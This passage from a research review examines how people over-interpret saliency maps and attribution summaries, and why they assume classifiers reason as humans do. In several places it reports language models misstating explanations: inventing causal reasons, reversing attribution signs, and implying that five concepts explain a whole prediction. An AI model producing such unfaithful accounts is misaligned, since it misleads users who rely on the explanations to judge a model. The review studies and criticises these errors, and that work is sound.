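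Some of the summaries claim much more than the heatmaps show. For a picture labelled "cheeseburger", one important feature map responded to the French fries. Its example photographs showed wooden sticks in parallel rows, so it may simply detect rows of long, thin objects. GPT-4o instead wrote that the fries reinforced the network's confidence because they commonly accompany cheeseburgers. The prompt encouraged this kind of reasoning. GPT-4o was instructed to look for a real-world association even when the concept wasn't in the picture, such as counting "sand" as recognised in a photograph of a camel on grass.

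The summary for a picture of a lizard also leaves out how much the unselected feature maps contributed. It assigns the five concepts 40.62%, 21.35%, 21.29%, 8.60% and 8.14% of the influence. These add up to 100%, so they are apparently shares among the five selected feature maps. A reader could easily conclude that the five concepts explain the whole prediction.

### Do newer language models do better?

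Newer language models still make mistakes when they put attributions into words. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used Qwen2.5-VL to describe word heatmaps and checked its claims against the attribution scores. Between 87% and 92% of the claims passed, depending on the attribution method. The model also extracted the claims and helped judge the less numerical ones, which may have made the check too lenient.

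Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 students multiple-choice questions about the explanations, and even novices scored 95%. The researchers suggest that the text helped novices catch up, since scores did not depend significantly on experience. But with scores this high, the questions may just have been easy.

Mistakes often match what the language model would have predicted without the scores. When researchers reversed the signs of some attributions in *How good is my story?* (2024), language models surprisingly often changed them back in the text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a fluent credit report that listed a borrower's age, income and reason for borrowing as raising the risk, when the scores showed that all three lowered it. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), more expensive language models generally make fewer such errors, but models sometimes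 invent a reason when nothing in the prompt seems to support a decision. These three studies used tables of personal or financial data. The same problem would matter for saliency maps, because a language model might treat a shortcut as implausible and explain it away.

In the most recent user study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanations with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. Five explained predictions from tables, one was a word heatmap of a biography, and one was a heatmap of a circuit board. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose by 0.19 for the word heatmap and by 0.53 for the circuit board.

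Truss and colleagues did not test what people had understood. They acknowledge that logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks for future work. Part of the gain may also have come from the text's explanation that yellow meant strong influence and blue meant little, which a one-line legend could have provided. The text also included an earlier study's finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a good reason to trust the system more but does not help anyone understand the map.

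A placebo summary, written for a different forecast, could separate the effect of a summary's content from the effect of having any text at all. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, given the SHAP scores and sometimes a written summary. Summaries didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a summary, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo.

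In another task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the input data to make the forecasts unreliable. The judging models detected this in 30% of cases without a summary and in only 15% with one. People might react differently from the models, and the summaries described a table of numbers rather than a heatmap. But an experiment like that of Feldhus and colleagues could easily include the placebo by giving some participants a summary written for another review with the same predicted label.

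## Over-interpretation: what users add to what the map says

GPT-3.5 added reasons to its summaries that were not in the saliency scores, and people can do the same when they read a plain heatmap. To detect this, an experimenter has to know what people concluded and whether the explanation supported it. The first experiment below used real saliency maps and recorded which features people thought a network relied on, but the researchers could not check whether they were right. In the next three, the researchers controlled what the explanation left open, but used charts, equations or example pictures instead of saliency maps.

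### Maps changed what people named more than what they could predict

Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. The researchers had deliberately not trained the network to the highest possible accuracy. It was right on six of the 14, missed the animal in four, and reported an animal that wasn't there in four.

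Next to each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training pictures with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example. Independently of that, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. The photograph they had to judge never had a map, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

The maps came from LRP, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer to the pixels. At each neuron, the inputs that raised its value share twice its score and the inputs that lowered it share the negative of that score, so the total stays the same. The researchers had also tried LIME in pilot studies, but most people preferred LRP because it traces contours instead of marking whole patches.

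Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% without maps (p = .045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither the maps nor the charts made participants more confident. Overall, participants overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right on 67.3% of the photographs when it was right on 42.9%.

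Most of the small gain seems to come from photographs where the network missed the animal. Across all participants, 36.7% of predictions for these photographs were correct. The paper's conclusion gives 43.8%, apparently for the people who saw maps. If the two groups were the same size, people without maps would have got about 30% right. On photographs that the network labelled correctly, both groups would have scored about 79%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, and only four photographs had missed animals. The pattern is also a little odd, because they considered the maps for these photographs nearly useless. Such a map highlights very little and can't mark the features the network would have needed to detect.

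The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named. For each photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Two researchers sorted the answers into parts and general attributes. Parts were things on or near the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, outline or a saddle. General attributes included background, colour and lighting. Parts made up 83.9% of the features named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often than people without, and the background and colour less often.

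The researchers used shares because some participants wrote far more than others. But a share can rise because people name either more parts or fewer attributes. The sorting also counted every mention of the background, even a tree, as a general attribute, though a map can highlight a tree. By this rule, a user who correctly said "snow" about the wolf classifier would have lowered the share. So the shift doesn't show that people overlooked things a map can't display.

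If the network really responded to the pixels around the horse's legs, people who named the legs had learned something true, so naming them isn't by itself evidence of over-interpretation. They would go wrong by drawing a further conclusion from the map.

### Why a highlighted leg is not a concept of legs

Users over-interpret a saliency map when they go from "the pixels here mattered" to "the network knows what legs are". The map only scores places in one photograph. To have a concept of legs, the network would need some part that responds to legs across many photographs, in different poses, colours and lighting, and to little else.

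Suppose LRP marks the legs of a brown horse in a green field in red. The network might be responding to legs, to long vertical edges in the lower half of the picture, or to a border between brown and green. Any of these could produce the same marks, so a user can't tell from this map alone which one it is, even though they would lead to different predictions for a horse lying down, a row of fence posts, or a brown horse on brown earth.

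Alqaraawi and colleagues give a similar example with trains. In a photograph that the network correctly labelled "train", the map marks the rails. The network also reported a train in a photograph that has none, and there the map marks lines near the bottom that look like rails. Someone who had seen only the first map might conclude that the network recognises rails. The second map suggests that the network responds to something less specific, although two pictures aren't enough to determine what that is.

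People divide a picture into meaningful parts, and they tend to assume that the network does too. But a network can use a pattern that crosses the boundary of a part, such as the edge of a leg together with a strip of grass. Fine maps may make this harder to notice. A bright line where a leg meets the grass marks the edge of both, but the viewer sees the outline of a leg.

Even a user who identifies the right feature doesn't know how much it matters. Hiding the legs might lower the score for "horse" by 0.1 or by 0.6, and the size of the drop could depend on whether the head was visible. A map also can't mark lighting or contrast because, like the sepia tone of the "retro" pictures, they have no specific location. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps could lead people to neglect such properties, but they also point out that people without maps may wrongly blame the lighting for an error.

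One recommendation is to show saliency maps together with a measure taken over many pictures. An existing method lets users define a concept, such as stripes, and then tests how sensitive the "zebra" score is to it. This helps answer whether the stripes affect the score, which users can't tell from a highlighted leg alone.

It is unknown whether participants believed the network had a concept of legs. The researchers asked for features, and "legs" is the shortest way to refer to that area of the picture. A participant could write "legs" while believing that the network only detects vertical edges.

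### Claims that the explanation leaves open

A more direct test is to offer people a claim that goes beyond the explanation and see whether they accept it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) did this with 200 UK crowd workers, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted a person's risk of disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), so there was no picture or text to highlight, and none of the explanations was a saliency map.

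Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, all for one type of model. For 101 people the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Both are simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were faithful, so any mistake came from how people interpreted them.

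For every explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall | 68% | about 20% |
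| Decision surface | plot of how one person's prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | sentence giving changed values that would have led to a low-risk prediction | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | equation with its coefficients, or a diagram of the tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate values in the table are calculated from the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' statistical model, because they show these results only in a chart. For example, the log-odds of a correct answer on the open statement were 0.92 lower for feature importance than for counterfactuals. With 39% correct for counterfactuals, that gives about 20% for feature importance. The same calculation reproduces the reported percentages for the settled statements.

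Random guessing among the three options would get 33% right. On the open statement, people did worse than that for three of the four explanations, because they usually picked "true" or "false".

Xuan and colleagues list all the statements in an appendix, which shows the kinds of inference people made. With the bar chart for logistic regression, one open statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars show how much each measurement matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. With the decision surface, the open statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements for this person. The plot shows only those two, so people can't use it to rank them against the other five.

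Participants also couldn't rely on their confidence to tell when they were wrong. For feature importance and model architecture, those who got the open statement wrong were significantly more confident than those who got it right.

### Did understanding the stated facts protect people?

Participants who did better on the four settled statements did not do significantly better on the four open ones (p = .10). The two scores could still be related, since a score out of four is a crude measure and most people got very few open statements right. Education was linked to better scores on both, so some people may be more careful readers.

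Xuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Their evidence comes mainly from the counterfactuals, where people did relatively poorly on the settled statement and best on the open one. Feature importance and decision surfaces were much easier to understand than model architecture, but people did not do significantly worse on the open statements for those two explanations.

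The pattern could also have come from how people used "cannot infer". If an explanation is confusing, people may choose that option more often for both statements, which would lower their score on the settled statement and raise it on the open one even if nobody understood the explanation's limits. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times in eight. Going by the percentages in the table, about 1.1 of those choices were correct, so about 0.8 were on statements that the explanation did settle. People chose the option only slightly more often when it was the right answer. Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident participants used the option more often and found little difference, but that check doesn't compare the four explanations.

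It is uncertain how far these results apply to saliency maps. The bar chart is the most similar format because it also scores each part of the input, but it summarises the model's behaviour over all inputs, whereas a saliency map explains one output. Like the bars, a gradient map without signs doesn't show the direction of an effect. Xuan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which users drew conclusions about the model's general behaviour from attributions for single predictions. Users make a similar inference when they see one highlighted leg and conclude that the model has a concept of legs.

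The format would suit saliency maps well. For a LIME map of the husky, a settled statement might be that the snow has a higher score than the ears, and an open one might be that the classifier would respond to snow in every other photograph. If people accepted the open statement more often when the map had many small superpixels than when it had a few large ones, that would be fairly direct evidence that granularity affects over-interpretation.

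### When a general description hides a mistake

Larger units and summaries leave out detail, so users have fewer marks to over-interpret. But the missing detail may be where the model went wrong. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people distinguish a harmless generalisation from an error when an explanation consists of example pictures.

Thirty-three participants saw 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" attributed to an AI. A heatmap marked the person, and five snippets from other photographs supposedly showed what the AI had seen there. Real methods of this kind pick pictures that activate the network in a similar way. Müller used no AI and assembled each set of snippets by hand to control how it differed from the photograph. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

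The middle column shows the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all photographs.

| Type of set | Example snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | people on the tracks doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking on, beside or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
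| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

People rated generalisations lower than precise sets and no higher than wrong actions, although Müller had expected generalisations to rate as well as precise sets and better than wrong actions. For example, an AI that apparently understood "being on the tracks" got about the same rating as one that apparently mistook walking for standing. People didn't overlook every error, since they were much stricter about the person's position relative to the tracks.

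Participants also wrote a short label for each set. About 94% of the labels for generalisations mentioned the relation to the tracks, but only 37% mentioned an action. For wrong actions, 96% mentioned the relation and 35% an action. A label like "person on tracks" fits generalisations, wrong actions and precise sets alike. Müller suggests that adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the pictures could help people recognise a generalisation. But the phrase is also true of the wrong-action set, so it might just as easily hide the mistake. A short written summary of a saliency map carries the same risk, although nobody in this experiment saw one.

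The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure approval rather than belief. A participant might notice that everyone in the snippets is standing, decide that this hardly matters, and give the set the same rating as one that generalises. Whether participants agreed with the AI's verdict also affected the ratings far more than whether the set was precise or a generalisation. When the AI called a scene dangerous and the set was precise, people who agreed gave it 90.8 on average and people who disagreed gave it 40.7. Müller also assumed that generalising over actions is harmless, but someone sitting on the tracks may be in more danger than someone walking across them, so it could be sensible to give the AI a lower rating for mixing them up.

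Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, avoided this last problem by using a feature that clearly should not matter, the scene's background. They showed 59 people sets of five pictures. Within each set, the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background each either matched the photograph every time or varied. A background that stays the same in all five pictures suggests that the AI is using it. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether the AI would recognise other scenes.

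The warning had little effect. Sets with a constant background got an average rating of 55.0 and sets with varied backgrounds got 53.6, which is not a significant difference. Forty people had no clear preference, 14 clearly preferred constant backgrounds, and five clearly preferred varied ones. When the distance from the tracks varied, people on the whole rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

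Müller and Klausing conclude that people don't penalise an AI for relying on the background and sometimes even reward it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. People clearly preferred a constant background when the action was also constant, but they showed no significant preference in the clearest case of a shortcut, a set where only the background stays the same and everything relevant varies.

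These snippets have the same problem as large superpixels. Each one contains a person, the tracks and the scenery, and nothing marks which of them affected the model's output. Users have to work it out by comparing the five snippets, just as they would have to compare several maps if a superpixel contained both a paw and some snow.

### Errors that fine and coarse units invite

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports another user experiment, in which pixel gradient maps were the least useful of the methods tested for a classifier that relied on the background, and the most useful for one that told leaves apart by very fine features. This suggests that both small and large units may fail, depending on what the model uses. The proposed explanation is that a pixel map looks noisy when the model uses the background, whereas Grad-CAM's cells are too large to pick out small details on a leaf.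 This is a hypothesis, since the methods differ in more than unit size.

The table combines this with the results above and the feature counts from Kares and colleagues. The third column lists what users did, and the fourth lists the evidence still needed to attribute that behavior to the size of the units.

| Units | Possible error | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | counting every mark as a separate feature | people reported more features with edge maps than with LIME | the extra features were wrong |
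| Fine | taking a marked part for a concept | people named parts such as legs more often with LRP maps than without maps | they credited the network with the concept, and larger units would prevent this |
| Fine | dismissing scattered marks as noise | pixel gradients were least useful when the model relied on the background | people ignored the marks because they looked noisy |
| Coarse | missing a small detail that decides the output | Grad-CAM was less useful than pixel gradients for leaves | the size of the cells was the reason |
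| Coarse | crediting everything inside a region | nothing | people would think the husky's paw mattered when only the snow did |
| Coarse | accepting a description that hides a mistake | people rated sets of pictures with a wrong action about as highly as harmless generalisations | the same happens with large regions or written summaries |

The neglect of colour and lighting is missing from the table because it doesn't depend on the size of the units.

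## Anthropomorphising: users expect the model to reason as they do

When users see a highlighted leg and assume the network has a concept of legs, they fill a gap in the map with an idea from human thinking. Psychologists have found this habit well beyond saliency maps. *Position* (2024), a critique of exaggerated claims about AI, cites research showing that people guess what an unknown agent is like by starting from what they know about themselves.

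"Anthropomorphising" can refer to at least three beliefs:

- The model will give the answer that the user would give. This is belief projection. For example, a user who recognises the animal in the snow as a husky expects the classifier to output "husky".
- A highlight shows what the model looked at or wanted to point out, as if a person had marked the picture.
- The model has a mind, with thoughts, wishes or feelings.

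People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone may expect a calculator to get the same answer they did without believing that it thinks. Belief projection is the easiest of the three to measure, and the main experiments with saliency maps are about it.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues told 631 crowd workers that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two labels the robot would give each one. The robot was actually a version of ResNet50, which classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly.

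One of the two options was always the true label. The other was the classifier's label if the classifier was wrong, or a label it often confuses with the true one if it was right. Participants never learned whether their predictions were correct.

Someone who recognises every picture and expects the classifier to agree would correctly predict all 50 of its correct answers and none of its 100 mistakes, or 33% overall. Random guessing would predict about 50% of each. The 76 people who saw no explanation predicted 85.3% of the correct answers and 32.5% of the mistakes, so their results were closer to those of someone who expects the classifier to agree with them than to random guessing.

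Other participants saw saliency maps, example photographs from both categories, or both. In one trial the photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, which the classifier had labelled "flagpole". Unlike Alqaraawi and colleagues, who showed maps only for other pictures, Yang and colleagues put a map on the very photograph that participants had to judge. They made it as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random masks, each of which hides some parts of the photograph in smooth blobs.
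2. Run the classifier on each masked photograph and record the probability pᵢ that it gives to its original label.
3. Average the masks, with more weight on those that kept this probability high.

Written as a formula, with mᵢ for mask number i, this is

map = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ pᵢ

A pixel gets a high score if the classifier tended to stick to its label when that pixel was visible.

Participants saw the map in one of two displays. The colour display laid colours over the photograph, from red for the most important areas through green to blue for the least. The blur display kept important areas sharp and blurred the rest. It left pixels with the highest importance score unchanged and replaced each pixel with the lowest score with the average of a square 30 pixels wide. Both displays used the same scores, so comparing them does not test the map's granularity, even though the blur removed detail from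 the photograph.

| Correct predictions | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 32.5% | 85.3% |
| Maps and helpful examples | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| Colour map, estimated | 43% | 76% |
| Blur display, estimated | 43% | 78% |

The first two rows are reported percentages. The last two are estimates, made by applying each display's separate effect to the percentages for people without explanations. Yang and colleagues give these effects as changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When the classifier was wrong, each display raised the log-odds of a correct prediction by 0.43, which takes 32.5% (log-odds of −0.73) to 43% (−0.30). When it was right, the colour map lowered the log-odds by 0.62 and the blur display by 0.49. All four effects were significant (p < .0001), but the two displays did not differ significantly.

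The maps probably also account for most of the improvement on mistakes in the second row. Helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, likewise found that maps helped people catch errors more than examples did, and that the combined effect of the two was not the sum of their separate effects.

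Yang and colleagues use "granularity" in a different sense, describing examples as explanations at the level of whole images and maps as explanations at the level of pixels. The examples were other photographs without any scores, so comparing them with maps doesn't show what happens when the units of a map get larger. The maps were also coarser than "pixels" suggests, because the masks used to make them varied over distances of about 22 pixels, a tenth of the photograph's width.

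### More insight, or only more doubt?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the maps help people model the AI as an agent whose beliefs may conflict with their own. But the average results would look similar if the maps made people doubt the classifier on every photograph. The maps moved people's predictions away from the true label by 0.56 log-odds when the classifier was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. People became more willing to predict a mistake, but these figures don't show that they got better at telling which photographs the classifier would get wrong.

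Users' overall accuracy rose because the classifier had misclassified two thirds of the photographs. With a classifier that is right on 75% of photographs, the same effects would lower the share of users' predictions that are correct from about 72% to 68%.

Random guessing does not explain the whole result. If the people with maps and helpful examples had guessed on 18% of the photographs and otherwise answered like the people without explanations, their score when the classifier was right would have fallen to the observed 79%. But they would have predicted only 36% of its mistakes instead of 44%.

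To measure familiarity, seven other people judged whether they could match each pair of labels to the pictures. Participants were worse at predicting the classifier's mistakes for familiar pairs, where they could easily see the true answer, but the maps weakened this effect. Yang and colleagues consider this weakening their most compelling evidence. It shows that the maps added the most doubt where people would otherwise have been surest, but they also did so when the classifier was right.

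It is also unclear whether participants were projecting their own reasoning onto the classifier. Yang and colleagues did not ask them what they saw in each photograph, and used the true label in place of their answers. On easy photographs, people will choose the true label whether they expect the classifier to think like a human or regard it as a reliable instrument.

These two expectations are easier to tell apart when people can reasonably disagree about a decision. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choices, which is harder to explain by faith in the model's accuracy. But averages don't show whether each person projected their own choice or expected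 the model to act like a typical human. The study also didn't involve saliency maps, although people who overrate emotionally strong words in a heatmap may be doing something similar.

### A formula for what users conclude from a map

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that users start with their own answer and then compare the map they see with the one they would have drawn. In the barn photograph, a user would probably outline the building to justify "barn" and the thin metal pole to justify "flagpole". A map that marks the weathervane resembles the drawing for "flagpole", so the user should move towards that label.

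The theory gives the user's belief that the model chose label c as

belief(c) = prior(c) · exp(−λd(c)) / sum of the same product over both labels

The prior is what the user expects without a map. The number λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. The distance d(c) is 1 minus the similarity between the map shown and the map that the user would draw for c:

similarity = Σ sᵢuᵢ / (√Σsᵢ² · √Σuᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i in the map shown, and uᵢ is its score in the user's drawing. The similarity is 1 if the two maps are proportional to each other and 0 if they don't overlap, so the distance also lies between 0 and 1. (The paper has another λ in front of the exponential, but it cancels out.) The exponential comes from older research on generalisation, which found that the less similar two things are, the less people apply what they know about one to the other.

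Suppose the user's prior is 0.8 for "barn" and 0.2 for "flagpole", or odds of 4 to 1. The map is at distance 0.2 from the drawing for "barn" and 0.1 from the drawing for "flagpole". The paper does not report the fitted value of λ, so this example uses λ = 10 for illustration. The map then multiplies the odds by exp(−10 × (0.2 − 0.1)) = 0.37, which reduces them to 1.47 to 1, and the belief in "barn" falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

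### The preregistered test

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which a ResNet50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. They registered six hypotheses before collecting the data. To provide the prior for each photograph, 41 people predicted the classifier's labels without maps. Another 46 made the same predictions with maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew the regions that mattered for the true label and for the other label.

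| Correct predictions | Without map | With map | With map, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

(These percentages are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.)

The results supported all six hypotheses. They also suggest that maps can raise doubt selectively, since predictions moved away from the true label by 14 points when the classifier was wrong and by only 3 points when it was right. The maps still made predictions less accurate for 33 of the 89 photographs.

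Across photographs, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (ρ = .86). This correlation overstates the theory's success, because the formula already contains the answers that other people gave to the same photographs without maps (the prior). The full formula also predicted answers significantly better than the prior alone (p = .006), which is stronger evidence for the theory. However, the prior alone assumes that maps have no effect. The paper does not test a fairer alternative, which would add the same amount of doubt to every photograph regardless of what its map shows.

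The formula also did better than a version that used the sum of the differences between pixels instead of the similarity measure (p = .02). Yang and colleagues had expected this because they consider single pixels too small to be meaningful features for people. But their similarity measure also compares maps pixel by pixel, so its success doesn't show that people compare larger units.

The drawings are also a weak point. People who drew for the true label only had to enclose the object, while those who drew for the other label had to enclose what they believed the robot had attended to. The first group may have outlined the barn itself rather than the parts they would expect a classifier to use. Yang and colleagues also excluded 95 of the 160 people in this group because their drawings differed too much from the others'. They averaged the remaining drawings, so the test measures what a group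 tends to conclude rather than whether individuals consult their own mental drawing.

### What the formula implies about coarse maps

If the theory is right, a coarser map could preserve belief projection. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

Suppose larger units change the distances in the barn example to 0.12 for "barn" and 0.10 for "flagpole". The map now multiplies the odds of "barn" by exp(−10 × 0.02) = 0.82, so the user's belief in "barn" only falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The user still expects the classifier to answer as they would, even though the map resembles the drawing for "flagpole" more closely than the one for "barn".

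A simplified photograph with four patches shows how this could happen. The patches are the weathervane, the roof, the wall and the sky.

| | Weathervane | Roof | Wall | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's drawing for "flagpole" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User's drawing for "barn" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine map | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse map | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse map averages the weathervane with the roof, and the wall with the sky. The fine map has a similarity of 0.98 to the drawing for "flagpole" and 0.14 to the drawing for "barn", compared with 0.71 and 0.50 for the coarse map. The gap shrinks from 0.84 to 0.21 because the coarse map puts the evidence for both labels in the same unit.

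The formula can also favour coarse maps. Suppose the true label is "flagpole", the classifier answered "barn", and the barn covers four patches. A fine map that marks only one of these patches has a similarity of 0.5 to a drawing of the whole barn. Averaging the score over all four patches raises that similarity to 1, while the similarity to a drawing of the pole stays at 0, so the coarse map would move the user further from their own answer. This case may be common because people who enclose an object draw a large filled region, whereas a fine map may mark a few scattered details inside it.

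Yang and colleagues tested neither case, since they used one kind of smooth map throughout. Those maps were fairly coarse but still changed people's predictions, so a coarse map can weaken users' expectation that the model reasons as they do.

The theory has a different problem with the husky on snow. A user would probably outline the animal for both "husky" and "wolf". A map that marks the snow is about equally far from both outlines, so the formula leaves the user's belief at the prior, whatever the size of the units. A user might well find the map strange and suspect a mistake, but the formula has no term for that suspicion.

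### Reading a highlight as a glance or a hint

In a 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants that the highlights showed what "the robot is looking at". *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), another heatmap study, introduced its classifier as a robot called Sam, referred to it as "he", and had it report its confidence in the first person. Such instructions may encourage the anthropomorphic reading that researchers warn users against.

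People usually recognise what they look at and have a reason for looking, but a saliency map doesn't imply that the model did either. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish causal attribution, or what caused the model's output, from social attribution, or the human behaviour that readers see in a highlight. They argue that even a faithful highlight can fail if the two don't match. A student may highlight a sentence because it contains a definition, because it is easy to forget, or because they disagree with it. Readers may look for a similar purpose in a word heatmap, even though it has none.

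*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) works out what readers are likely to add to an explanation. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday categories people use to explain why someone acted as they did. The paper illustrates four of them with a self-driving car that misreads a speed limit of 20 km/h as 50 km/h, hits a bump and crashes into a wall.

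| Folk concept | Meaning | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | how the actor takes the world to be | the software represents the limit as 50 km/h |
| Representation cause | what in the world produced that representation | the sign, and debris on the camera |
| External cause | what affected the outcome without affecting the representation | the bump in the road |
| Contrast case | what would have happened otherwise | with a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly |

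A saliency map gives a representation cause, because it marks the part of the input that mattered. It usually doesn't show how the model represents that part, and for text it also doesn't show which change would have made a difference.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the heatmap highlights "Mexican". One reader might assume the classifier treats the word as a nationality and would respond similarly to "Indian". Another might assume it treats the word as a kind of food and would respond similarly to "fish". The heatmap fits both assumptions, so a reader who is wrong would find out only when the classifier behaved unexpectedly on another review.

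Changing the size of the units does not fill this gap. Highlighting the phrase "Best Mexican" would leave both assumptions untested, and a finer map of a photograph would narrow down the place without showing what the network detects there. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, for example, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell benign from malignant lung tumours, and its maps highlighted the tumours. That might satisfy a doctor, but the maps don't show which parts of a tumour the network used. Chung and colleagues suggest that higher resolution or signed scores could help. Higher resolution might show that only the edge of a tumour mattered, but the doctor could still wrongly assume that the network judges the edge by the same signs a radiologist uses.

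Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting users test their assumptions on the model. A user who replaces "Mexican" with "Indian" and then with "fish" can see two of the missing contrast cases directly. The paper reports no user experiment on this, so its examples show mistakes that people could make when reading a heatmap but not how often they make them.

### Do heatmaps lead people to ascribe a mind?

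No published user study seems to vary the granularity of a saliency map and measure anthropomorphising directly, and the closest ones measure something else. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, lists a 2019 experiment by Biessmann and Refiano that varied the explanation method and segment size. Participants in the experiment classified pictures of faces from restricted information. The review's summary mentions a risk that people will copy the AI's errors when explanations are easy to use, which concerns people's own answers rather than their beliefs about the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, students rated whether each map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification, then picked the most comprehensible map and briefly explained why. None of these questions was about whether the model seemed human-like.

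Research on other systems suggests that wording affects how human-like a system seems more than a picture does. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studied a decision-support AI using the Godspeed questionnaire, in which people rate how human-like a system seems. Human-like writing clearly raised the ratings, a human photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name alone had none. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an earlier study found that both computer science students and non-experts inferred from explanations, especially those in natural language, that AI had human-like mental abilities. A heatmap without text, whatever the size of its units, may therefore encourage this belief less than a human-sounding summary would.

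The choice of measure could change the result. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates language about perception ("the model sees"), thought ("the model thinks") and intention ("the model wants"). A participant who writes that the classifier "saw" the snow may only be using a convenient verb. But people may also deny a belief that affects how they describe a system. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people's descriptions implied that even the least human-like robots had mental capacities. Earlier research had found that people who are asked directly ascribe such capacities only to robots that look sufficiently human. A questionnaire might therefore show no difference between fine and coarse heatmaps even if people described the classifier in more human terms after seeing one than after seeing the other.

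## Finding real shortcuts and seeing patterns that are not there

A user who expects a classifier to recognise wolves the way people do has no reason to check whether it relies on snow. A saliency map might help, because a bright patch on the background can reveal this shortcut. But a bright patch can also convince the user that the classifier relies on something it doesn't use. Experiments need to measure both outcomes, but some well-known ones measure only the first.

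### Why a study needs a sound classifier as well as a flawed one

A hit is a user's report of a shortcut that the classifier uses, and a false alarm is a report of a pattern that it doesn't use. To count false alarms, experimenters need a classifier that they know is free of the shortcut, such as one trained on photos in which wolves and huskies appear on snow equally often.

Here is an example with invented figures. Two groups of users examine one flawed and one sound classifier, each group with a different display.

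| Invented example | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 70% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Display B | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

Display A finds more shortcuts, but its users say nearly the same thing about both classifiers. The last column measures how well users tell the two apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

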